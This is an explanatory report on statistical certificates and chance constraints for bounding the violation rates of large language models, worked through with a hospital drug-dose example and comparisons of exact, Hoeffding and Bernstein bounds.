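# Statistical guarantees for the performance of large language models, including chance constraints

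## What a statistical guarantee adds to a test score

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that generates text in reply to a prompt. Developers usually report a model's performance as a test score, the share of questions it answered acceptably. A statistical guarantee is a stronger statement that puts an upper limit on how often the model will break some requirement on prompts nobody has tried yet. A second number limits how often the method used to produce such guarantees gives a false one. The methods come from mathematical statistics and from operations research, the mathematics of planning. Operations research contributed the chance constraint, a requirement that some condition hold with at least a stated probability. A planner can use it to pick the cheapest or most useful option among those that fail rarely enough.

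### From 300 clean answers to a claim about use

For example, an evaluator might put 300 test questions to a model that answers hospital staff's questions about drug interactions. A pharmacist checks every answer and finds no serious errors, so the model scores 100%. The score describes those 300 answers, and anyone who trusts the pharmacist's judgment can accept it without further assumptions.

If the hospital buys the system, its staff will ask perhaps 10,000 questions a month, most of them different from the 300 test questions. The hospital wants to know how many of the replies will contain a serious error. Estimating that number from the test score requires an assumption about what the test questions and the future ones have in common.

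A guarantee usually assumes that the test prompts and the prompts users will send later are drawn at random from the same population. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025), a review written for statisticians, sets the problem up this way. Given a prompt, the model draws an answer from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next. The prompts also have a distribution, the *input distribution*, which represents everything users will send. A judge (here the pharmacist) records 1 if the answer breaks the stated requirement, which is a *violation*, and 0 if it does not. The *violation rate* is the probability of a 1 when prompt and answer both vary at random. Dobriban therefore treats evaluation as inference about a population mean, in which the evaluator uses n recorded zeros and ones to bound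 the violation rate. An operator can remove the randomness in the answers by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, but the prompts still vary, so the same method applies.

Now suppose the true violation rate is exactly 1%. One answer is clean with probability 0.99, and 300 independent answers are all clean with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. At any higher rate a clean run is less probable still. So an evaluator who states "the violation rate is at most 1%" only after 300 clean answers out of 300 will make a false statement in fewer than 5% of such tests, whatever the true rate. Such a statement is a *certificate*. The 1% is the *tolerance*, ε, the largest violation rate the user accepts. The 5% is the *error probability*, δ, and 1 − δ is the *confidence*. (Papers often write α for ε, and many write β for δ.)

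The score does not include this information. Dobriban mentions that evaluators like to use fresh problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has six a year. A model that solves all six also scores 100%, but even if the six were random draws from some population of problems, the same calculation at 95% confidence would give an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate for that population. The textbook standard error does not capture this uncertainty, because it is zero when the sample has no failures.

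The calculation for the drug questions assumed that the results were independent. Statisticians call data *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) when each item is a separate draw from one distribution. Suppose the evaluator had instead used 30 questions and asked each of them ten times. In the worst case, the model gives ten equivalent answers to each question, and the 300 results carry no more information than 30 would. A model with a 1% violation rate would then have a 74% chance of showing no violations, and the upper limit at 95% confidence would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

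Some methods need only the weaker condition that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally probable. If the evaluator draws 300 different prompts at random from a log of 50,000, the draws are slightly dependent, because no prompt can come up twice, but they are exchangeable. Prompts taken in order of arrival are not exchangeable if the users or their questions change over the period. If such a change occurs between testing and use, it is called a *distribution shift*, and the 300 answers no longer support a guarantee about the 10,000.

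Even when every condition holds, the certificate is a *marginal* guarantee, meaning that it covers the average over prompts. Suppose one drug comes up in 0.5% of questions, and the model gets all of those questions wrong and every other question right. The claim that the error rate is at most 1% is true, but it is useless to a ward that prescribes mainly that drug. A random test of 300 questions would also have a 22% chance of including none about the drug. A *per-prompt* guarantee instead covers the randomness in the model's answers to one fixed prompt, and it requires repeated answers to that prompt.

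### How often the system fails, and how often the procedure misleads

The tolerance ε is the failure rate allowed when the system is in use, while the error probability δ is the chance that the test gives a wrong verdict because of which questions were sampled. A different set of 300 questions might have led to a different verdict. People easily confuse ε and δ because both appear as percentages close to 0 or 100.

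A buyer who mistakes the confidence level for the share of sound answers may accept far more errors than intended. Suppose the vendor uses the same 300 clean answers but chooses δ = 0.1% instead of 5%. The data then support a tolerance of 2.3%, because 0.977³⁰⁰ is about 0.001. The vendor advertises the system as "certified with 99.9% confidence". The hospital accepts at most ten serious errors a month in its 10,000 questions, which is a violation rate of 0.1%. It takes the 99.9% for the share of sound answers and buys the system. However, the certificate does not rule out a true rate near 2.3%, or almost 230 serious errors a month. To support the hospital's limit at 95% confidence, the vendor would have needed about 3,000 clean answers.

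Improving the confidence level also takes fewer test answers than lowering the bound on the error rate, so vendors have a reason to advertise confidence. Starting from ε = 1% and δ = 5%, a tenfold cut in δ takes about 230 more error-free answers, while a tenfold cut in ε takes about 2,700 more. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), a paper on control engineering, notes the same asymmetry in a related bound, where the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

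A subtler misreading takes δ to be the probability that a particular certificate is false. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 systems, all of which have a violation rate of 1.1%. About 36 of them will produce 300 clean answers and get the certificate "at most 1%", and all 36 certificates will be false. The procedure's guarantee still holds, because only 3.6% of the tests produced a false certificate, below the 5% limit. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) calls the corresponding probability of success *a priori*, meaning that it applies before anyone has seen the data. The number of false certificates in circulation also depends on how many bad systems people submit for testing, which δ does not measure.

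### Chance constraints

A certificate concerns one existing system. Often, though, a planner still has to choose among many options and wants the best of those that rarely fail. The chance constraint was developed for such a problem in the oil industry.

Chance-constrained programming grew out of a heating-oil problem, according to Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*. Standard Oil of New Jersey wanted a plan for making, storing and distributing heating oil, and demand depended on the weather. The first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game, so the plan had to withstand the worst weather within set limits. The modellers found that this credited nature with a "clairvoyant malevolence" that didn't fit how weather behaves. Company policy was to meet all demand, but they found several past occasions when the company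 had been unable to and had needed extraordinary measures from outside. They therefore wrote the policy as a rule that must hold almost all the time. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) presented the heating-oil work, and *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented the approach in general terms.

The standard form today, close to the one in Geng and Xie's review *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), is

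minimise f(x) subject to P( g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here x is what the planner controls, f(x) is its cost, and ξ is a random quantity that the planner learns only after choosing x. The requirement holds when g(x, ξ) ≤ 0. The planner may use only those x whose violation rate, P( g(x, ξ) > 0 ), is at most ε.

Suppose a depot has to decide how much oil to stock for the coming week. Demand follows a normal distribution with mean 1,000 barrels and standard deviation 100. Storage costs money, so the depot wants the smallest stock that covers demand with probability 95%. That is the 95th percentile of demand, 1,000 + 1.645 × 100, or about 1,165 barrels. For 99% it is 1,233 barrels, and no finite stock gives 100%. Van Ackooij, Zorgati and colleagues (2011), in *Chance Constrained Programming and Its Applications to Energy Management*, give the general rule that a single requirement with a random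 limit reduces to an ordinary inequality on a percentile.

When there are several requirements, chance constraints can apply to each one individually or to all of them jointly. If the depot holds 1,165 barrels at the start of each of ten weeks, it satisfies ten *individual* chance constraints at 95%. But if demand in different weeks is independent, the probability of getting through all ten without a shortage is 0.95¹⁰, or only about 60%. A *joint* chance constraint at 95% requires at least a 95% probability of no shortage over the whole period. One way to satisfy it, whatever the dependence between weeks, is to allow each week a 0.5% chance of a shortage, which takes 1,258 barrels. This can overstock the depot when demand is strongly correlated between weeks. *Chance-constraint method* (Li, 2015) compares the two kinds of constraint for a pension fund that buys three types of bond to cover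 fifteen years of payments. Replacing the yearly constraints with a joint one moves money into short-term bonds and leaves less cash at the end.

*Summary of András Prékopa's Scientific Results*, from RUTCOR, his own research centre at Rutgers, credits Prékopa with the general version of joint constraints. It calls the Charnes and Cooper formulation incomplete because that formulation constrained each condition separately and ignored dependence among the random quantities. However, Miller and Wagner had already studied joint constraints in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965). Prékopa's lasting contribution was to show when the joint problem is manageable. In *Logarithmic concave measures with application to stochastic programming* (1971), he introduced a class of distributions, including the multivariate normal, for which the logarithm of the probability is a concave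 function of the decision. For many linear problems, the permitted decisions then form a convex set, so any local minimum of a convex objective is also a global minimum.

In all these examples the planner knows the distribution. Charnes and Cooper assumed normal distributions with known parameters (*A generalisation of the chance-constrained Charnes-Cooper approach*, 2025), so their constraint contains only one probability, ε. The second probability is needed when the planner has only data. Suppose the depot has 300 independent records of weekly demand and stocks enough to meet the largest. Shortages will occur in more than 1% of weeks only if all 300 records fell below the 99th percentile of demand, which has probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The calculation is the same as for the 300 drug questions.

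The scenario approach replaces the unknown distribution with sampled cases and requires the decision to hold in every one. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) includes a version of its main theorem. For convex problems with d quantities to choose and a unique solution, δ is at most the probability of fewer than d successes in n trials that each succeed with probability ε. With d = 1, as in the depot example, this bound is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With d = 10 and the same 300 records, it is about 0.999, so the procedure may mislead 99.9% of the time, which is no useful guarantee. The planner uses the same records to choose the decision and to check it, so choosing more quantities requires more data. The same problem arises for language models when x is a prompt, a threshold or a set of weights.

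### Score, certificate and proof

To obtain a statistical guarantee, the evaluator still has to run the model and have someone grade the answers, so such guarantees are an alternative to empirical evaluation only in a limited sense, though they are commonly presented as one. They differ from ordinary evaluation in the claim made at the end and the conditions on which it depends.

| | Test score | Statistical certificate | Deterministic proof |
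| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim in the hospital case | 0 of 300 tested answers had a serious error | The violation rate is at most 1% (δ = 5%) | No prompt can lead to a serious error |
| Conditions | Correct grading | Correct grading, a random sample from the input distribution, an unchanged model, a pass rule fixed beforehand | A formal definition of "serious error" and an analysis of the whole model |
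| After one bad answer in 300 | 99.7% | No certificate at these settings | The claim is false |

The last row is where score and certificate differ most in practice. One bad answer lowers the score by a third of a percentage point. But a model with a 1% violation rate produces at most one error in 300 answers about 20% of the time, so an evaluator who certified on that result would exceed the 5% limit. The evaluator has to accept a larger ε or collect more answers under a plan that allows for it. Discarding the question the model got wrong, or repeating the test until a run has no errors, makes δ meaningless. These conditions are a burden, and Dobriban says the statistical methods in his review remain mainly in the research phase and that their eventual usefulness is still open.

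A proof that covers every input would make sampling unnecessary. Engineers can provide one for some software, but nobody can currently do so for a large language model. There are too many prompts to check one by one, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of length 100. The alternative is to derive the model's behaviour from its internal structure, but Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, argues that this is practically intractable because the models have billions to nearly trillions of interacting parameters. Su expects it to remain so. He is a statistician arguing that the field needs statisticians, so his forecast deserves some caution. His description of the present, however, agrees with that of Dobriban, who writes that researchers can rigorously analyse only individual components in isolation, such as the final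 step that turns probabilities into words. Outsiders cannot inspect even the components of the most powerful commercial models and see only the answers.

A proof also requires an exact definition of the property to be proved, which can be hard to give. "The output is a valid date" can be defined exactly, and developers can restrict generation so that basic formatting rules hold. But there is no exact definition of "the answer contains no serious medical error", and in the hospital's case the closest substitute is the pharmacist's judgement of each answer.

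## Writing the requirement as a chance constraint

Suppose the hospital also wants a model that reads clinical notes and enters each patient's drug doses in a table. A pharmacist can fairly easily tell whether a single dose is wrong by comparing the entry with its note. But "wrong at most 1% of the time" can be interpreted in several ways, and a model can satisfy one interpretation while badly failing another.

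In the form used for the oil depot, the hospital's problem is

minimise f(s) subject to P( H(x, y) = 1 ) ≤ ε.

The decision s is the system's configuration, such as the instruction in the prompt, a confidence threshold or the model's weights, and f(s) is its cost. The letter x, which stood for the depot's stock, now stands for the prompt containing the note. The distribution of the model's output y depends on s, and H(x, y) is the judge's score, 1 or 0.

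### The note, the answer, or both

The constraint has no definite meaning until the hospital decides what counts as random. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, defines a violation rate for each prompt, R(x) = P( H(x, y) = 1 | x ), in which only the model's sampling varies. The marginal constraint limits the average of this rate over the input distribution, and the per-prompt constraint limits it for the note at hand:

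marginal: E[ R(x) ] ≤ ε

per-prompt: R(x) ≤ ε

Mohandas also lets ε differ between prompts, so the hospital could set a stricter limit for notes that mention insulin.

Suppose 2% of notes record a change of dose, such as "reduce prednisolone from 40 mg to 30 mg". The model enters the old dose half the time on these notes and gets all other notes right. The marginal violation rate is 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, so the system meets the marginal constraint at ε = 1% despite a 50% error rate on dose changes. The marginal constraint still limits how common notes with a high error rate can be. By Markov's inequality, if the average of R(x) is at most ε, the share of notes with R(x) of at least r is at most ε/r. For ε = 1% and r = 50% this bound is 2%, so notes with a 50% error rate are as common in this example as the constraint allows.

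"Half the time" could also mean two things here. The model might get each dose-change note wrong on half of its attempts, so that R(x) = 0.5 for each. Or it might always get half of these notes right and the other half wrong, so that R(x) is 0 or 1. The marginal rate is 1% either way. Asking the model several times and comparing the answers would expose the problem only in the first case, because in the second the wrong answers would agree with each other. If the operator removes all randomness from the answers, every R(x) is 0 or 1, and a per-prompt constraint with any ε below 1 requires a correct answer.

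A later section describes how to check a per-prompt constraint as repeated answers to one note arrive. Some notes will fail the constraint no matter how many answers the hospital draws. Mohandas points out that ambiguity or missing context can make a prompt intrinsically risky. A note that gives a dose without its unit is one example.

One compromise is to apply the marginal constraint within groups, P( H = 1 | x in group ) ≤ ε. The hospital must name the groups beforehand and collect enough notes from each. Certifying ε = 1% at δ = 5% takes 299 clean answers per group. A random sample of 299 notes would contain only about six dose changes, so to certify that group the hospital would have to search its records for more or sample about 15,000 notes.

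The person checking can also add randomness. If two pharmacists read an unclear note differently, the recorded 0 or 1 depends on who was on duty. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings to filter toxic replies and defines risk over the prompts, the model's sampling and the inconsistency of the raters.

### Average error and large errors

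So far we have counted each dose as either right or wrong, but the hospital may care more about how wrong it is. Let Z be the size of the error as a percentage of the correct dose, so that entering 15 mg when 10 mg is correct gives Z = 50%. The hospital could limit the mean error by requiring E[Z] ≤ μ.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that a limit μ on the mean loss allows frequent large losses. The paper is about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, but the proof applies to any loss that is never negative. Call a loss above τ unacceptable, where τ > μ, and choose any probability p for which pτ < μ. Suppose the loss is τ + η with probability p and zero otherwise, so that its mean is p(τ + η). Because pτ < μ, some positive η is small enough to keep this mean within the limit, yet the loss exceeds τ with probability p.

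In the dose table example, the hospital might limit the mean error to 5% and count any error above 50% as dangerous. A model that is wrong by 55% on 9% of notes and exact on the rest would pass with a mean error of 4.95%, even though it makes a dangerous error in about one note out of eleven. A passing model cannot do much worse than this, because Markov's inequality again limits the frequency of errors above τ to at most μ/τ, which is 10% here. The hospital could therefore hold dangerous errors to 1% by lowering the mean limit to 0.5%, but it would then reject a model that has a 1% rounding error on every dose and never makes a dangerous error.

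Even the μ/τ limit fails when losses can be negative. Entesari and Fazlyab measure how much worse a model performs on each safety example after fine-tuning, and this change is negative wherever the model has improved. Gains on easy examples can then cancel serious regressions on others in the average. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore constrain the share of examples on which the change exceeds τ.

For doses, that constraint is P( Z ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − ε. People in finance would write it using the *value at risk* (VaR), the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 1 − ε. Geng and Xie note that a chance constraint on a single requirement is equivalent to a limit on the VaR. In the dose example, "at most 1% of errors exceed 50%" means the same as "the 99% VaR is at most 50%".

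VaR does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) does, because it is the average loss in the worst ε share of cases. The general formula, which also works when many cases tie at the boundary, is

CVaR = the minimum over γ of γ + E[ max(Z − γ, 0) ] / ε.

The table compares four invented models, with VaR and CVaR taken at the 99% level (ε = 1%).

| Model's errors | Mean | VaR | CVaR | Notes with error above 50% |
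| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: every dose off by 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | none |
| B: 1% of doses off by 60% | 0.6% | 0% | 60% | 1% |
| C: 1% of doses ten times too high | 9% | 0% | 900% | 1% |
| D: 9% of doses off by 55% | 4.95% | 55% | 55% | 9% |

A mean limit of 5% rejects only C. The chance constraint, which allows at most 1% of errors to exceed 50%, rejects only D. It accepts C, even though C's misplaced decimal points could kill someone. A CVaR limit of 50% accepts only A.

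CVaR is never smaller than VaR, so a limit on CVaR implies the chance constraint with the same threshold. For any t > 0, max(1 + (Z − τ)/t, 0) is at least 1 whenever Z exceeds τ, and it is never negative, so its mean is at least P( Z > τ ). Requiring that mean to be at most ε therefore enforces the chance constraint. Multiplying by t, writing γ for τ − t and rearranging turns the requirement into γ + E[ max(Z − γ, 0) ]/ε ≤ τ, and some γ satisfies this when CVaR is below τ. The CVaR limit is a popular substitute in optimisation because it is convex in the decision whenever the loss is, while the chance constraint often isn't. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) describes CVaR as the tightest conservative convex approximation.

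The CVaR constraint can still be far too strict for a hospital that only wants to limit how often dangerous errors occur. A model that makes tenfold errors on 0.5% of notes makes half the permitted number of dangerous errors, but its CVaR is 450%. Whether the hospital should reject this model depends on how much worse it considers a tenfold error than a 60% one.

CVaR is also harder to establish from data, because the worst 1% of 300 test notes is only three notes. If tenfold errors occur on one note in a thousand, they add 90 percentage points to the CVaR of an otherwise perfect model, yet there is a 74% chance that 300 test notes include none of these errors. Geng and Xie warn that replacing the true CVaR with its sample value may fail to enforce the chance constraint, and that the number of samples needed is unknown.

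A requirement phrased as a percentile can sound stricter than it is. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) describes an organisation that wants 95% confidence that the 80th percentile of its chatbot's toxicity scores is at most 0.125. In this report's terms, δ is 5% and ε is 20%, so up to one reply in five may exceed 0.125 by any amount. The paper's method can also bound CVaR, which Chen and colleagues prefer because quantiles often understate the tail.

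### Severity thresholds

A hospital can largely avoid choosing between VaR and CVaR by setting several thresholds. It might allow errors above 10% on at most 5% of notes, errors above 50% on at most 1%, and tenfold errors on at most 0.01%. This rules out model C while permitting an occasional moderate error. The strictest limit is hard to certify because it takes about 30,000 notes without a tenfold error.

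When failures differ in kind, they have no common measure of size. Mohandas gives each kind of violation a weight, adds up the weights of the violations in an output to get a cost C, and requires P( C > τ ) ≤ ε. The hospital might give a misspelt drug name a weight of 1 and a wrong dose a weight of 10, and set τ = 5. A wrong dose then counts as a severe violation, while a single misspelling doesn't. But a note with six misspelt drug names has a cost of 6, so it also counts as severe. If the hospital doesn't intend that, it should use the largest weight instead of the sum.

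Mohandas also suggests ranking requirements and enforcing the most important ones deterministically where possible. For example, ordinary software can refuse every entry above a drug's maximum dose. Such a rule needs no ε, and it also caps the size of an overdose. The cap helps with CVaR because Chen and colleagues assume bounded losses in their theorem.

### Several requirements at once

A useful entry needs the right drug, the right number, the right unit and the right frequency. As with the depot's weekly shortages, the hospital could constrain each field separately or the whole entry jointly:

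separate: P( field k wrong ) ≤ εₖ for each k

joint: P( any field wrong ) ≤ ε

If each of the four fields is wrong on 1% of notes, between 1% and 4% of entries contain at least one error. The share is 1% when all four errors fall on the same notes, perhaps because the scan was illegible, and 4% when no two errors fall on the same note. If the errors are independent, it is 3.9%.

The depot met its joint constraint by dividing the 5% tolerance equally among ten weeks. This works because the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, a result called the *union bound*, or usually the Bonferroni inequality in optimisation papers. For a joint limit of 1% on the dose table, an equal split gives each of the four fields 0.25%. An unequal split might give 0.05% each to the number and the unit, where mistakes are most dangerous, and 0.45% each to the other two.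 *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) reports that planners typically choose the equal split, because optimising the shares as well usually makes the problem intractable.

As at the depot, the split is too strict when failures tend to occur together. If the four fields fail independently at 0.25% each, the joint rate is 0.996%, just under the 1% limit. If they all fail together on illegible scans, the joint rate is only 0.25%, and the hospital has enforced a limit four times stricter than it wanted. *Ambiguous Joint Chance Constraints under Mean and Dispersion Information* (Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues, 2016) cites a demonstration that the approximation can get substantially worse as the number of positively correlated requirements grows.

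For testing, the hospital can more simply replace the joint constraint with an equivalent constraint on one indicator, which the pharmacist records as 1 if any field is wrong. Mohandas defines violations this way, and for numerical requirements Geng and Xie similarly constrain the largest of the separate losses. At δ = 5%, the single indicator needs 299 error-free entries, whereas showing that one field has an error rate of at most 0.25% takes 1,197. The union bound remains useful when different teams test the fields on different data, or when an optimiser cannot handle the maximum. Geng and Xie caution that taking the maximum can destroy structure that made the separate constraints easy to solve.

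### Counting only the answers returned

The system may leave an entry blank and pass the note to a pharmacist. This is an abstention, and the hospital must decide whether blank entries count in the denominator. Let A = 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. The candidates are

P( H = 1 and A = 1 ) ≤ ε

P( H = 1 | A = 1 ) ≤ ε

Suppose the system receives 1,000 notes, answers 100 and gets 5 of those wrong. It violates the requirement on 0.5% of all notes, so it meets the limit on "violation and answered" at ε = 1%. But a nurse who reads a filled-in entry faces a 5% chance that it is wrong.

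A system can meet the weaker limit by answering fewer notes, without answering them any more accurately. Chen and colleagues assign zero loss to a declined reply and acknowledge that a system can then reach any risk level by abstaining on everything. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026), which also filters toxic replies, scores abstention the same way. This is reasonable for toxicity, because a declined reply contains nothing toxic and the harm depends on how many toxic replies users see in total. Likewise, a hospital that wants to limit the number of wrong doses per month can use the weaker limit. If staff will act on each entry without checking it, the hospital needs the conditional limit.

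Mohandas uses the definition of conditional probability to rewrite the conditional constraint as E[HA] ≤ ε E[A], which allows fewer wrong entries when the system answers fewer notes. For every 1,000 notes, the first constraint allows ten wrong entries whether the system answers 1,000 or 100, while the conditional one allows ten if it answers 1,000 and one if it answers 100. If the system never answers, the conditional probability is undefined, so the hospital should also require a minimum answering rate or make answering part of the objective, for instance by maximising P(A = 1) subject to the conditional constraint.

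Abstention lowers the conditional rate only if the system abstains more often when it would have been wrong. Mohandas gives the example of a model that is wrong 10% of the time and reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers. No confidence threshold can bring the rate among its answers below 10%. The conditional constraint also makes testing slower, though it doesn't add to the pharmacist's work. A system that answers 10% of notes has to process about 2,990 of them to produce 299 answers for the pharmacist to check.

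### Repeated use

Each of these constraints applies to a single answer, but the hospital will ask for many. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2021) gives values of at most 5% as typical choices of ε for cautious planners. That may suit a one-time decision. But if a ward processes 100 notes a day, and each independently has a 5% chance of violating the constraint, the chance of at least one wrong entry on any given day is 99.4%.

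At ε = 1%, the chance of at least one violation among 100 independent answers can be as high as 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Suppose the ward wants to keep that chance below 5%. This is a joint constraint with 100 requirements, one per answer, and the union bound gives each a tolerance of 0.05/100 = 0.05%. At δ = 5%, the hospital then needs about 5,990 clean test answers instead of 299. Assuming independence would relax the tolerance only to 0.0513% and save about 150 test answers. The ward therefore loses little by using the union bound, which holds under any dependence between answers.

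The error probability δ doesn't accumulate in this way, because all 100 answers rely on one test, and if its certificate is false, it is false for all of them. δ does accumulate when the hospital issues new certificates. If it tests twelve updated versions of the model in a year, each with δ = 5%, the chance that at least one receives a false certificate can reach 46% even when the tests are independent.

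The difference between marginal and per-prompt rates also matters when prompts are repeated. Suppose the system rereads every patient's note on ten successive days, and the model errs half the time on the 2% of notes that record a dose change and never on the rest. Treating the ten readings as independent draws at the marginal rate of 1% would suggest that 9.6% of patients get at least one wrong entry. In fact only about 2% do. These are nearly all the patients with a dose change, and they get five wrong entries each on average. Both calculations give the same expected total number of wrong entries.

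A ward that can catch and correct an occasional mistake might instead require at most one violation in 100 answers, with 95% probability. If the answers are independent, a violation rate of 0.356% is low enough, and the hospital can certify it with about 840 tests that produce no violations.

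## Certifying a fixed system from a random sample

Suppose the hospital has chosen a system and will not change it. Once ε and δ are set, the hospital can certify the system using a random sample of notes and a short calculation.

### How many clean tests a tolerance requires

The 300 clean answers about drug interactions supported a 1% limit because any system with a higher violation rate gives that many clean answers in a row less than 5% of the time. The same reasoning works for any tolerance. The hospital fixes n in advance such that

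(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

and certifies only after n clean answers. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)), which is close to ln(1/δ)/ε when ε is small. At δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the hospital needs roughly 3/ε clean answers.

| Tolerance ε | Clean tests needed (δ = 5%) | Pharmacist's time at one minute per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |
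| One in a million | about 3 million | about 28 years of full-time work |

No analysis of the same pass/fail results can reduce the number of tests required. With 298 tests, a system with a failure rate just above the 1% limit has a slightly more than 5% chance of passing them all, so any rule that certifies a system after no failures would wrongly certify this one too often.

The rule protects the buyer, but it often rejects good systems. A system with a violation rate of 0.5%, half of what the hospital tolerates, completes 299 tests without a violation only 22% of the time. Even a system with a 0.1% rate passes only 74% of the time. The hospital can reduce this risk by allowing some violations in a larger sample. If it allows one, it needs 473 tests instead of 299, and the system with the 0.1% rate then passes 92% of the time. Allowing two violations requires 628 tests, and allowing four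 requires 913.

The hospital has to pick one of these plans before it sees any results. Suppose it plans for 299 clean answers, finds one violation, and then collects 174 more answers to try to qualify under the 473-test plan. A system at the 1% limit now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Evaluators who want to look at results as they arrive need a bound designed for that, and those who certify the best of several tested systems also need a correction.

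### Exact, Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds

The *Clopper–Pearson bound*, published in 1934, extends the zero-failure rule to any number of violations. If k of n answers are violations, the upper bound u is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) uʲ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j = 0, …, k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer violations when the true rate is u. At any higher rate this probability would be smaller than δ, so the evaluator can rule those rates out. With k = 0 the equation becomes (1 − u)ⁿ = δ, which is the zero-failure rule again. One violation in 300 answers gives u = 1.57%.

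Many papers report a two-sided interval, which has both a lower and an upper limit and allots δ/2 to each. A hospital that only cares about the upper limit needs fewer answers if it uses a one-sided bound. Lowering the upper limit to 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 error-free answers with a one-sided bound and 368 with a two-sided interval.

In a small sample, a single answer can determine whether a policy is certified. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds to certify policies that decide when a model should answer. It bounds two different error rates and allows a 5% error probability for each. For the small model Gemma 2 2B, 0 errors in 41 cases gave an upper bound of 7%, and 0 in 22 gave 13%. The tolerance for the second error rate was 50%, so a policy with 6 errors in 22 cases passed with a bound of 47%, while one with 7 errors failed with a bound of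 52%.

Clopper–Pearson requires results that are either 0 or 1. *Hoeffding's bound* works for any score between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true mean ≤ sample mean + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

If the hospital used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the violation rate and found no violations, the square-root term would have to be at most ε, which requires n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε²). For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is 14,979 tests without a violation, fifty times as many as the exact bound requires. Hoeffding's inequality requires more tests because its margin doesn't depend on the data. The margin has to be wide enough for a fair coin toss, which has a standard deviation of 0.5, whereas an indicator that equals 1 only 1% of the time has a standard deviation of about 0.1.

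An *empirical Bernstein bound* estimates the variation from the sample. In a standard version, with V for the sample variance,

true mean ≤ sample mean + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

When there are no violations, V is zero and only the last term remains. That term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while Hoeffding's margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the difference grows quickly as the tolerance gets stricter.

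| Clean tests needed at δ = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clopper–Pearson (one-sided) | 299 | 2,995 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 862 | 8,609 |
| Hoeffding | 14,979 | 1,497,867 |

For yes-or-no violations, there is no reason to use anything but the exact bound. Certifying with Hoeffding's bound is also valid, but it wastes almost all of the pharmacist's work.

The other two bounds are for graded scores. Suppose the hospital scores each dose by the size of its error, capped at 100%, and finds a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 5% over 1,000 notes. Hoeffding's bound on the true mean is 5.9%, and the Bernstein bound is 3.3%.

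Bernstein's advantage over Hoeffding disappears in small samples. *Lumos* (2025), which specifies certification tasks for language models, uses Clopper–Pearson with 200 or 1,000 samples for some of them. For a privacy task, its judge returns a range for the probability that the model will not reveal an email address, and *Lumos* applies a Bernstein bound to 50 samples. In the version given above, the last term at n = 50 is 17.6 percentage points even if the scores don't vary at all, which already exceeds Hoeffding's entire margin of 17.3 points.

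### Error bars in ordinary evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, complain that benchmark results rarely come with any measure of statistical uncertainty. When they do, it is usually an error bar based on the central limit theorem, which treats the average as normally distributed:

p̂ ± 1.96 √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ),

where p̂ is the observed rate. Apart from having zero width after a clean test, this interval can mislead when there is a single violation. For one violation in 300 answers it runs from −0.32% to 0.99%. Its upper end is just below the hospital's 1% tolerance, although the exact one-sided bound on the same data is 1.57%.

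Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations to see how often such intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and repeated the simulation five times. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions.

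The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over models of every ability, most of which are far from perfect. The shortfall is much larger for reliable systems. If the true violation rate is 1%, a sample of 100 contains no violations 37% of the time. The interval then shrinks to the single point zero and excludes the true rate, so its actual coverage is about 63%.

As replacements, the paper recommends the Wilson interval, which is also approximate but more accurate in small samples, and a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior. Bowyer and colleagues prefer both to Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too conservative in practice. That is sound advice for error bars on a chart, where coverage close to 95% on average is good enough. But a certificate has to limit the probability of wrongly certifying a system for every bad system, and the Wilson interval doesn't. Its one-sided upper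 limit after n clean answers is z²/(n + z²) with z = 1.645, which falls to 1% at n = 268. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1% produces 268 clean answers 6.8% of the time, so a certificate based on the Wilson limit would exceed the promised 5% probability of wrongly certifying it.

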